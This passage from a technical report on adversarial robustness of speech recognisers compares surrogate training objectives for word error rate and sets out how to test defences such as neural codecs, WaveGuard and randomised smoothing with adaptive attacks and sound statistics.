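| Squared error on the signal | 11.1% | 3.02 | 4.86 |
| Retrained CER predictor | 13.4% | 2.81 | 3.61 |
| The same, with normalised spectrograms | 11.7% | 2.70 | 1.56 |
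| The same, also with random masking | 10.0% | 2.92 | 1.39 |

Even with the predictor retrained, the basic version increased CER, the score it was meant to improve. The final version normalised the strength of each frequency band and hid random parts of the spectrogram, which gave the predictor more varied examples. It left much more noise in the audio than training on squared error did, but produced fewer recognition errors. The improvement over using no front end was one percentage point on a small test set.

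A retrained predictor can also fail on unfamiliar audio. In *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*, De Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026) trained the same enhancement network with and without a MetricGAN-type PESQ predictor. On recordings similar to the training data, the predictor raised PESQ from 3.35 to 3.42. On a different, harder collection, it lowered PESQ from 2.21 to 2.16, and word accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.7% with QuartzNet and from 87.6% to 86.1% with a CTC version of Parakeet. De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the predictor generalised poorly because its training data covered few noise levels.

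Even a perfect predictor would reproduce the weaknesses of the score it predicts. In *The PESQetarian*, De Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) trained an enhancement network directly on a slightly modified, differentiable version of PESQ. The network reached a PESQ of 3.82, but it added high-pitched artefacts, and listeners rated its output below the unprocessed noisy recordings. Its output had a WER of 8.5%, compared with 8.3% for the unprocessed recordings and 7.6% after training on squared error instead. They also raised average PESQ from 1.97 to 3.46 just by replacing the first sample of each noisy recording with a huge value.

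To use a retrained predictor in a defence against attacks, the developer would have to replace the noisy recordings with attacks on the current defence. This raises two problems that the experiments with noise did not test. First, if the recogniser returns only text, the attacker in the training loop has no gradient from it either. Attacking through the predictor would mainly find audio that misleads the predictor, which may not mislead the recogniser. Second, if strong attacks push CER to the 100% limit whatever the defence does, the predictor learns to return 100% for all of them and provides no gradient. Varying the attack strength would help with the second problem.

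### Smoothed edit distances

The recurrence for edit distance contains two steps without a useful gradient, the test of whether two words differ and the choice of the smallest of three values. One way to smooth them is to replace the test with $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the words match, and the minimum with

$$\text{softmin}(a, b, c) = -\tau \ln\big(e^{-a/\tau} + e^{-b/\tau} + e^{-c/\tau}\big)$$

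A small $\tau$ makes this almost equal to the true minimum, and a large one makes it smoother. Take a single reference word, "human", and a recogniser that must choose between "human" and "real". The three values are then 2, 2 and $1 - p$:

| Probability of "human" | Actual errors | Smoothed, $\tau$ near 0 | Smoothed, $\tau = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 0.49 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
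| 0.51 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.24 |

Both smoothed versions fall steadily as the correct word becomes more probable. But with $\tau = 1$, a perfect match has a negative distance, because the formula also includes suboptimal alignments.

*Soft edit distance for differentiable comparison of symbolic sequences* (Ofitserov, Tsvetkov and Nazarov, 2019) develops a smooth edit distance for tasks such as clustering sequences. A recurrence calculates the distance and its gradient in polynomial time. *Learning with Differentiable Algorithms* (2022) uses a smoothed recurrence to train an image classifier on handwritten characters, with the edit distance between pairs of strings as the only supervision. *Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attacks on Categorical Sequence Classifiers* (2020) instead trains a network on about two million examples to predict the WER between two sequences,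 for use in attacks on classifiers.

A CTC recogniser outputs blanks and repeated symbols, which the program would have to merge before comparing words. In an encoder-decoder recogniser, the probabilities at each position depend on the tokens already produced, so a single table of probabilities describes only one possible transcript. Both types usually output pieces of words, so the number of wrong pieces can differ from the number of wrong words.

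### Targets from the edit-distance table

*Optimal Completion Distillation for Sequence Learning* (2018) uses the exact edit distance to find the best next tokens after any unfinished transcript. Suppose the true transcript is "This is the human ASR output" and the recogniser has written only "is". The program compares this with every beginning of the true transcript. The smallest distance, 1, occurs for the empty beginning, for "This" and for "This is". The words that follow these beginnings are "This", "is" and "the", and each of them still allows the recogniser to finish with a single error. If training weights them equally, the loss for the next word is

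$$-\tfrac{1}{3}\big[\ln P(\text{This}) + \ln P(\text{is}) + \ln P(\text{the})\big]$$

with each probability conditional on the audio and on the "is" already written. Unlike ordinary cross-entropy, this loss trains the recogniser on its own mistakes, and it needs no smoothing because the edit distance only determines the targets.

The method could be useful under strong attacks, when the candidates in an N-best list may all be equally bad and so give no gradient. Training would still have a target, because the method takes the best next words from the speaker's sentence. If the recogniser has written "Transfer is sand", for example, those words are "the" and "human". For a defence with a frozen recogniser, the gradient would pass through the recogniser to the front end. The front end might then learn to help the recogniser recover after a mistake instead of preventing the first one, so ordinary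 cross-entropy would still be needed. A limited search found no tests of this application either.

The table compares the methods as possible training objectives for a defence:

| Stand-in | What it needs | Main bias | Evidence under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houdini | Transcripts, recogniser gradients and one search per update | Almost no gradient when the wrong transcript is far ahead, and none when the transcript is correct | Cisse and colleagues used it to attack a recogniser; no defence found |
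| Frozen predictor | Scored recordings for training the predictor | Misleading gradients on unfamiliar audio | None found for a defence; Braun and Gamper tested a WER predictor on ordinary noise |
| Retrained predictor | Transcripts and repeated use of the recogniser, but not its gradients | Errors on audio outside the predictor's training data | None found for a defence; Sawata and colleagues tested a CER predictor on ordinary noise |
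| Smoothed edit distance | Transcripts, token probabilities and recogniser gradients | Distances that are too small, and counts of tokens instead of words | None found in speech recognition |
| Targets from the edit-distance table | Transcripts, the recogniser's own partial outputs and its gradients | Counts of tokens instead of words, and training on recovery after mistakes | None found for a defence |

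## Testing whether a trained defence is robust

The attacks used to test a defence also optimise a substitute for WER. Nafez and colleagues, for example, measure an attack's success by WER, but the attack works by raising the CTC or cross-entropy loss. A low WER under attack can therefore mean that the defence works, or only that the attack produced a weak perturbation.

### What an attack can and cannot prove

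Let $W(\delta)$ be the WER of the defended system when the attacker adds $\delta$, and let $\hat\delta$ be the perturbation that the test attack finds. Then

$$W(\hat\delta) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} W(\delta)$$

The defender wants to know the right-hand side, which is the worst case. The test measures only the left-hand side, so its result is a lower bound on the worst case. Testing more recordings makes the measurement more precise but does not close the gap between the two sides.

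One cause of the gap is that the loss and WER can favour different perturbations. Suppose a recogniser gives each of ten correct words a probability of 0.9:

| Perturbation | Effect | Cross-entropy | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All words keep a probability of 0.9 | 1.05 | 0% |
| A | One word falls to one in a billion | 21.7 | 10% |
| B | All ten words fall to 0.3, each behind a wrong word with 0.6 | 12.0 | 100% |

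An attack that maximises the loss ends up with A, even though B ruins the whole sentence. In practice one wrong word can lead to others, so the contrast is usually smaller. But the loss for a single word has no upper limit, while WER counts that word as one error.

The attack may also fail to maximise the loss, because PGD can stop at a perturbation that no small step improves. This probably happened when Joshi and colleagues tested the denoiser with a frozen recogniser. At the highest perturbation limits, a single FGSM step caused more errors than 500 steps of PGD.

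A tester can narrow the gap without a gradient for WER by counting word errors at intermediate steps, keeping the perturbation that causes the most, and repeating the attack with other starting points and losses. The tester should take the worst result for each recording, not the results of the attack with the worst average. Suppose one attack causes a WER of 80% on the first of two recordings and 10% on the second, and another attack does the reverse. Each attack averages 45%, but an attacker who can run both reaches 80% on both recordings.

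Liao and colleagues similarly used error rates to choose their attack settings. They tried several strengths on separate recordings and kept the one that caused the most errors. However, they counted these errors on the undefended recogniser, so the chosen settings may not be the most damaging for a defended system.

A mathematical guarantee would limit the worst case from above. Olivier and Raj prove one for randomised smoothing. Suppose that, after the defence adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the transcript has a WER below some value $k$ with probability $p > 0.5$. A WER below $k$ then remains more likely than not after any perturbation with a Euclidean norm below

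$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.02$ and $p = 0.99$, $R$ is about 0.047. A perturbation that changes every sample of a ten-second recording by 0.001 has a norm of 0.4, more than eight times as large. The guarantee therefore does not cover even fairly quiet attacks, and estimating $p$ with useful confidence takes thousands of transcriptions per recording. Developers mostly have to rely on attacks.

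### Blocked gradients and random defences

An adaptive attack needs a gradient through both the defence and the recogniser. Some defences contain a step that blocks this gradient, such as rounding or MP3 compression. The simplest remedy, also used in codec training, is to treat the step as the identity in the backward pass. This works well if the step's output stays close to its input, sample by sample. It can fail if the defence rebuilds the waveform, because changing one input sample may then affect the output very differently from how it would under the identity.

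A more accurate remedy replaces the blocking step with a smooth version in the backward pass. For a codec, which picks the codebook entry $e$ nearest to a vector $r$, a smooth version could be a weighted average of all entries:

$$\tilde q = \frac{\sum_e e \cdot \exp(-\|r-e\|_2^2/\tau)}{\sum_e \exp(-\|r-e\|_2^2/\tau)}$$

In the earlier example with codebook entries of −1, 0 and 1, an attack moved the encoder's output from 0.83 to 0.86, and the real quantiser returned 1 both times. With $\tau = 0.5$, the smooth version's output moves from 0.79 to 0.81. Its gradient is therefore nonzero and depends on the codebook, unlike the gradient of the identity.

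Random defences cause a different problem. If the defence adds fresh noise $z$ every time it runs, the gradient from a single run is noisy. An adaptive attack therefore averages the gradients from $K$ runs:

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \nabla_\delta\, L\big(f(g(x+\delta,\, z_i)),\, y\big)$$

Olivier and Raj measured how much this matters for their smoothed recogniser. The table shows WER in per cent under untargeted PGD on 100 LibriSpeech recordings, for different minimum signal-to-noise ratios:

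| Gradient | 35 dB | 30 dB | 25 dB | 20 dB | 15 dB | 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From one run | 29 | 39 | 54 | 66 | 90 | 100 |
| Average of 16 runs | 34 | 46 | 60 | 70 | 92 | 100 |

Without averaging, the measured error rate would have been four to seven points too low for the four quieter attacks. Averaging reduces the noise in a gradient, but it cannot correct a gradient that points in the wrong direction.

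### An apparent best setting for neural codecs

Prescott and colleagues' codec study shows how much the choice of attack can change a conclusion. They placed EnCodec, DAC and Mimi in front of Whisper's base model and wav2vec 2.0, and tested them on 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings. For comparison, they also tested MP3 and Opus, a conventional speech and music codec, at about the same bitrate. All attacks were untargeted.

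In the first test, the attacker did not know about the codec. At a limit of 0.001, Whisper had a WER of 38.46% without a defence, 19.22% with Opus, 10.53% with EnCodec and 8.94% with Mimi. Because the bitrates were nearly equal, the amount of compression alone cannot explain the advantage of the neural codecs.

They then varied the number of codebooks from 2 to 32. WER under attack was lowest with about four to eight. Using fewer lost too much of the speech, which raised WER even on clean recordings, while using more preserved more of the perturbation. Prescott and colleagues also measured the share of the codec's codes that changed under attack, which rose with the number of codebooks. Across settings, the rank correlation between this share and WER was above 0.7 for every combination of codec and recogniser, and 0.99 for DAC with Whisper. WER stayed fairly low until the attack had changed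 80% to 90% of the codes, then rose sharply.

Next they ran an adaptive attack that treated the codec as the identity in the backward pass and averaged eight gradients. Because it took more computation, they tested only moderate limits. The table shows WER in per cent for both kinds of attack. The adaptive attack had twice the limit:

| Front end | Whisper, unaware attacker, 0.01 | Whisper, adaptive, 0.02 | wav2vec 2.0, unaware attacker, 0.01 | wav2vec 2.0, adaptive, 0.02 |
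|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 29.50 | 107.46 | 23.30 | 30.14 |
| Opus | 40.47 | 55.08 | 38.77 | 46.97 |
| EnCodec | 38.96 | 24.66 | 11.68 | 18.84 |
| DAC | 26.91 | 16.09 | 10.84 | 14.23 |
| Mimi | 32.06 | 23.15 | 10.21 | 13.52 |

The Whisper results for the neural codecs cannot be close to the worst case, although an earlier version of the study concluded from such results that codecs with a moderate number of codebooks remain robust to adaptive attacks. An attacker with a limit of 0.02 may use any perturbation that the limit of 0.01 allows, including one that ignores the codec. The worst case for DAC at 0.02 on the same recordings is therefore at least 26.91%, but the adaptive attack reached only 16.09%. Both standard errors are below one point, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

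Varying the attack's settings did not reveal the problem, because every variant relied on the same inaccurate identity approximation. Prescott and colleagues tried different numbers of averaged gradients, different amounts of noise and up to 500 iterations, and WER changed by less than 2%. Such stability can be mistaken for evidence that the attack has found the worst perturbation.

Prescott and colleagues later replaced the identity with a relaxed version of the quantiser. The new attack caused far more errors, and the advantage of a moderate number of codebooks largely disappeared. They now attribute the earlier favourable result to poor optimisation. A developer who had chosen six codebooks because of the first test would have tuned the defence to an attacker who does not know about the defence. They limit their conclusions to these two recognisers and to untargeted attacks on read English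 speech with a bounded maximum norm.

### WaveGuard and its adaptive tests

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) had encountered the same problem with their detector, *WaveGuard*. Like Kühne and colleagues' detector, WaveGuard flags a recording if processing changes its transcript by more than a threshold. Hussain and colleagues tested five transformations on 100 Common Voice recordings and their attacked versions, with DeepSpeech as the recogniser, and set the thresholds using separate recordings.

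An attacker who knows about the detector needs the recogniser to output the target phrase both before and after the transformation. The table shows the percentage of recordings that the detector classified correctly, where 50% is no better than guessing. The limits are fractions of full amplitude:

| Transformation | Unaware attacker | Adaptive, 0.015 | Adaptive, 0.031 | Adaptive, 0.122 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
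| Lower sampling rate and back | 100 | 50 | – | – |
| Coarser quantisation | 98.5 | 50 | – | – |
| Filtering | 99.5 | 50 | – | – |
| Mel-spectrogram and back | 100 | 95.5 | 84 | 50 |
| Linear predictive coding | 100 | 86 | 72.5 | 50 |

The five transformations look almost equally good against an attacker who is unaware of them. The adaptive attack defeats three of them at the smallest perturbation limit. The other two are harder to defeat because they rebuild the audio from a compact description of speech. Linear predictive coding, for instance, estimates a filter that imitates the speaker's vocal tract and sends random noise through it. The attack needed clearly audible perturbations to defeat these two transformations, averaging about 0.07, more than 25 times as large as those needed against the undefended recogniser.

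The results for linear predictive coding depend on how the gradient is computed. When Hussain and colleagues treated the transformation as the identity in the backward pass, the detector caught every attack, even at a limit of 0.49, where the perturbation was louder than the speech. The identity is a poor approximation because the transformation's output starts from random noise, so its samples do not correspond to those of the input. The attack succeeded when they used a differentiable version of the transformation, which showed that the first test had overstated the detector's robustness.

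Raising the failed attack's perturbation limit eightfold, from 0.061 to 0.49, did not bring the transcripts any closer to the target phrase, which was a warning sign. The best possible attack does at least as well under a larger limit, because the larger limit still allows every smaller perturbation. If the limit is large enough, the attacker can replace the speech entirely, and no defence can recover the words. A test should therefore include one very large limit, and if the defence still appears to work there, the attack is probably flawed.

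A developer's own adaptive test can also be incomplete. Hussain and colleagues describe an earlier detector that compares the transcript of a recording's first part with the matching part of the full transcript. Its developers had tested it against attackers who knew the method, but a later attack that accounted for several possible lengths of the first part fooled the detector every time.

### Attacks outside the training limit

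A strong adaptive attack on the waveform still covers only small changes to the waveform. The changes that Liao and colleagues made in a speech-feature space and turned back into audio with a vocoder fall outside this limit. The table repeats some of their results, which come from 999 LibriSpeech recordings, and adds WaveGuard's transformations, which they used to clean the audio, as well as an attack that places the same short sound before every recording. All values are WER in per cent:

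| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | AudioPure | WaveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 5.72 | 6.17 | 6.76 |
| PGD | 61.06 | 8.69 | 8.38 | 15.47 |
| Same sound before every recording | 99.52 | 6.11 | 6.80 | 7.62 |
| Changes in a speech-feature space | 75.43 | 71.26 | 70.86 | 57.03 |

Adversarial training and AudioPure kept word error rate below 9% under projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks, but not under feature-space changes. This is probably because neither defence's training objective includes regenerated speech with altered features.

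The added sound caused the highest WER of any attack on the undefended recogniser but was almost harmless to the defended ones. A tester who had chosen an attack by its WER on the undefended system would have concluded that all three defences were nearly perfect.

To check that the high error rates were not due to unintelligible speech, Liao and colleagues asked ten volunteers to listen to the altered recordings. The volunteers transcribed them with a WER of 5.47% and could not tell 86% of them from the originals. The vocoder was not the main cause of the errors either, since regenerated audio had a WER of only 6.6% when the objective left out the recogniser's loss.

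No single norm fits such different kinds of change, so the attacks did not share a perturbation limit. Liao and colleagues instead required each attack to score at least 2.5 on three automatic measures of speech quality. The table therefore does not rank the attacks at equal strength. None of them was adapted to the defences, so even the 71% is a lower bound. The English results are more reliable than the Chinese ones, in which AudioPure had a higher error rate on clean speech (27.67%) than under three of the attacks. This suggests a mistake in that column.

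Tests of a trained defence should include attacks that its training did not. For example, TransferBreaker's error rates for Whisper-medium in Polish more than doubled within the same waveform limit when the attacker had the private model instead of the public one.

### Which error rates to report

A report should give benign and ground-truth WER for an untargeted attack, and add target WER for a targeted one. It should also give each rate without the defence, measured on the same recordings with the same text normalisation.

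Some attacks have no fixed limit and keep increasing the perturbation until they succeed, so error rates hardly distinguish between defences. In Olivier and Raj's targeted test, ground-truth WER was 100% for every system and target WER was never above 8%. The useful figure was the signal-to-noise ratio at which the attack succeeded. It was 27 dB for the undefended recogniser, 16 dB with MP3 compression, and 14 or 8 dB with smoothing and retraining, depending on the amount of added noise. Smoothing and retraining also raised benign WER from 8% to 11% or 14%.

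A report should also explain how it treats error rates above 100%. Olivier and Raj count them as 100%, but Prescott and colleagues do not, since their average for MP3 is 107.46%. That average has a standard error of 7.18 points, compared with 0.92 for DAC in the same test, probably because a few transcripts contain a great many inserted words.

### What 100 recordings can show

Attacks take a lot of computation, so many studies test only 100 recordings. The uncertainty of an average WER depends on how much the individual rates vary. If their standard deviation is $s$, the standard error for $n$ recordings is

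$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side. Prescott and colleagues report a WER of 26.91% with a standard error of 0.65 for Whisper behind DAC, and 32.06% with a standard error of 0.63 behind Mimi. If both figures come from 1,000 recordings, the standard deviation is about 20 points, and a test on 100 recordings would have had these intervals instead:

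| Codec | 1,000 recordings | 100 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| DAC | 25.6% to 28.2% | 22.9% to 30.9% |
| Mimi | 30.8% to 33.3% | 28.2% to 36.0% |

With 100 recordings for each codec, the difference of 5.2 points would have an uncertainty of about 5.6 points, so it could be due to chance. Testing both defences on the same recordings reduces this uncertainty, because a recording that is difficult for one is usually difficult for the other. If the two sets of error rates have a correlation of 0.7, the uncertainty falls to about 3.1 points.

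A tester can calculate such an interval without assuming a particular distribution. A program randomly draws 100 recordings with replacement from the 100 in the test, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates the difference in WER between the two defences on this selection. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. The program has to draw whole recordings rather than single words because errors within a recording are related.

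One hundred recordings are enough to detect a large effect, such as the drop from 94.05% to 25.40% that Joshi and colleagues found after fine-tuning their denoiser through the recogniser. They are too few to detect small differences in benign WER. The same fine-tuning raised benign WER from 4.63% to 5.70%, which is about 21 more errors in 2,000 words if the recordings average 20 words each. Measuring benign WER requires no attack, so a developer can easily use all 2,620 recordings in LibriSpeech's clean test set.

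The choice of recordings also matters. Olivier and Raj used the first 100 utterances of the test set. If the files are ordered by speaker, these include only a few voices. A random selection, or a fixed number of recordings per speaker, would represent the test set better.

Zero successes in 100 attempts do not prove that an attack's success rate is zero. If the true rate were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no successes. More importantly, a confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of recordings. The interval for Prescott and colleagues' first adaptive attack on DAC runs from about 14% to 18%, yet a simpler attack had already reached 26.91% at half the limit.

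### Comparing two training objectives

To test whether expected word errors are a better training objective for a front end than the recogniser loss, a developer should train two versions that differ only in the loss. As in the earlier test with two copies of a front end, the network, data, number of updates and procedure for generating training attacks should be the same. Otherwise the comparison has the same flaw as Joshi and colleagues' comparison of denoisers, which changed the loss and the training attacks together.

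The developer should also tune both objectives equally. If one has a weight to adjust, such as the share of cross-entropy, the developer should choose it on separate recordings and give the other objective as many trials, for example with different learning rates. Training on expected word errors takes longer per update because of the beam search, so a second comparison with equal computing time would show whether the recogniser loss could do as well with more updates.

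Using the same test attack on both versions means running the same procedure separately against each, with the same limits, number of steps and number of restarts. If the tester instead computes perturbations against one version and replays them to the other, the second version will usually look more robust because the perturbations were not computed against it.

The loss that the test attack maximises can also favour one side. A front end trained on the recogniser loss has practised against attacks that maximise exactly that loss. If the test uses only this attack, it resembles the training of one version more than that of the other. The tester should therefore run attacks with both losses and combine them by taking the higher WER for each recording. The following figures are invented to illustrate how the ranking could change:

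| Trained on | Attack maximises recogniser loss | Attack maximises expected word errors | Worse result for each recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser loss | 20% | 33% | 36% |
| Expected word errors | 24% | 27% | 31% |

Training on the recogniser loss would appear four points better with the first attack alone, but it is five points worse with both attacks.

One version may also have a lower WER under attack but a higher benign WER, in which case its objective may only have made the processing stronger. The developer can check this by training each version at several settings, such as different weights on clean recordings, and comparing the two where their benign WER is about the same.

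Two training runs with the same objective can give different results because of random choices, such as the order of the training recordings. If three runs with one objective have WERs of 24%, 27% and 30% under attack, a single run at 25% with another objective is no evidence of an improvement, even if the test includes many recordings.
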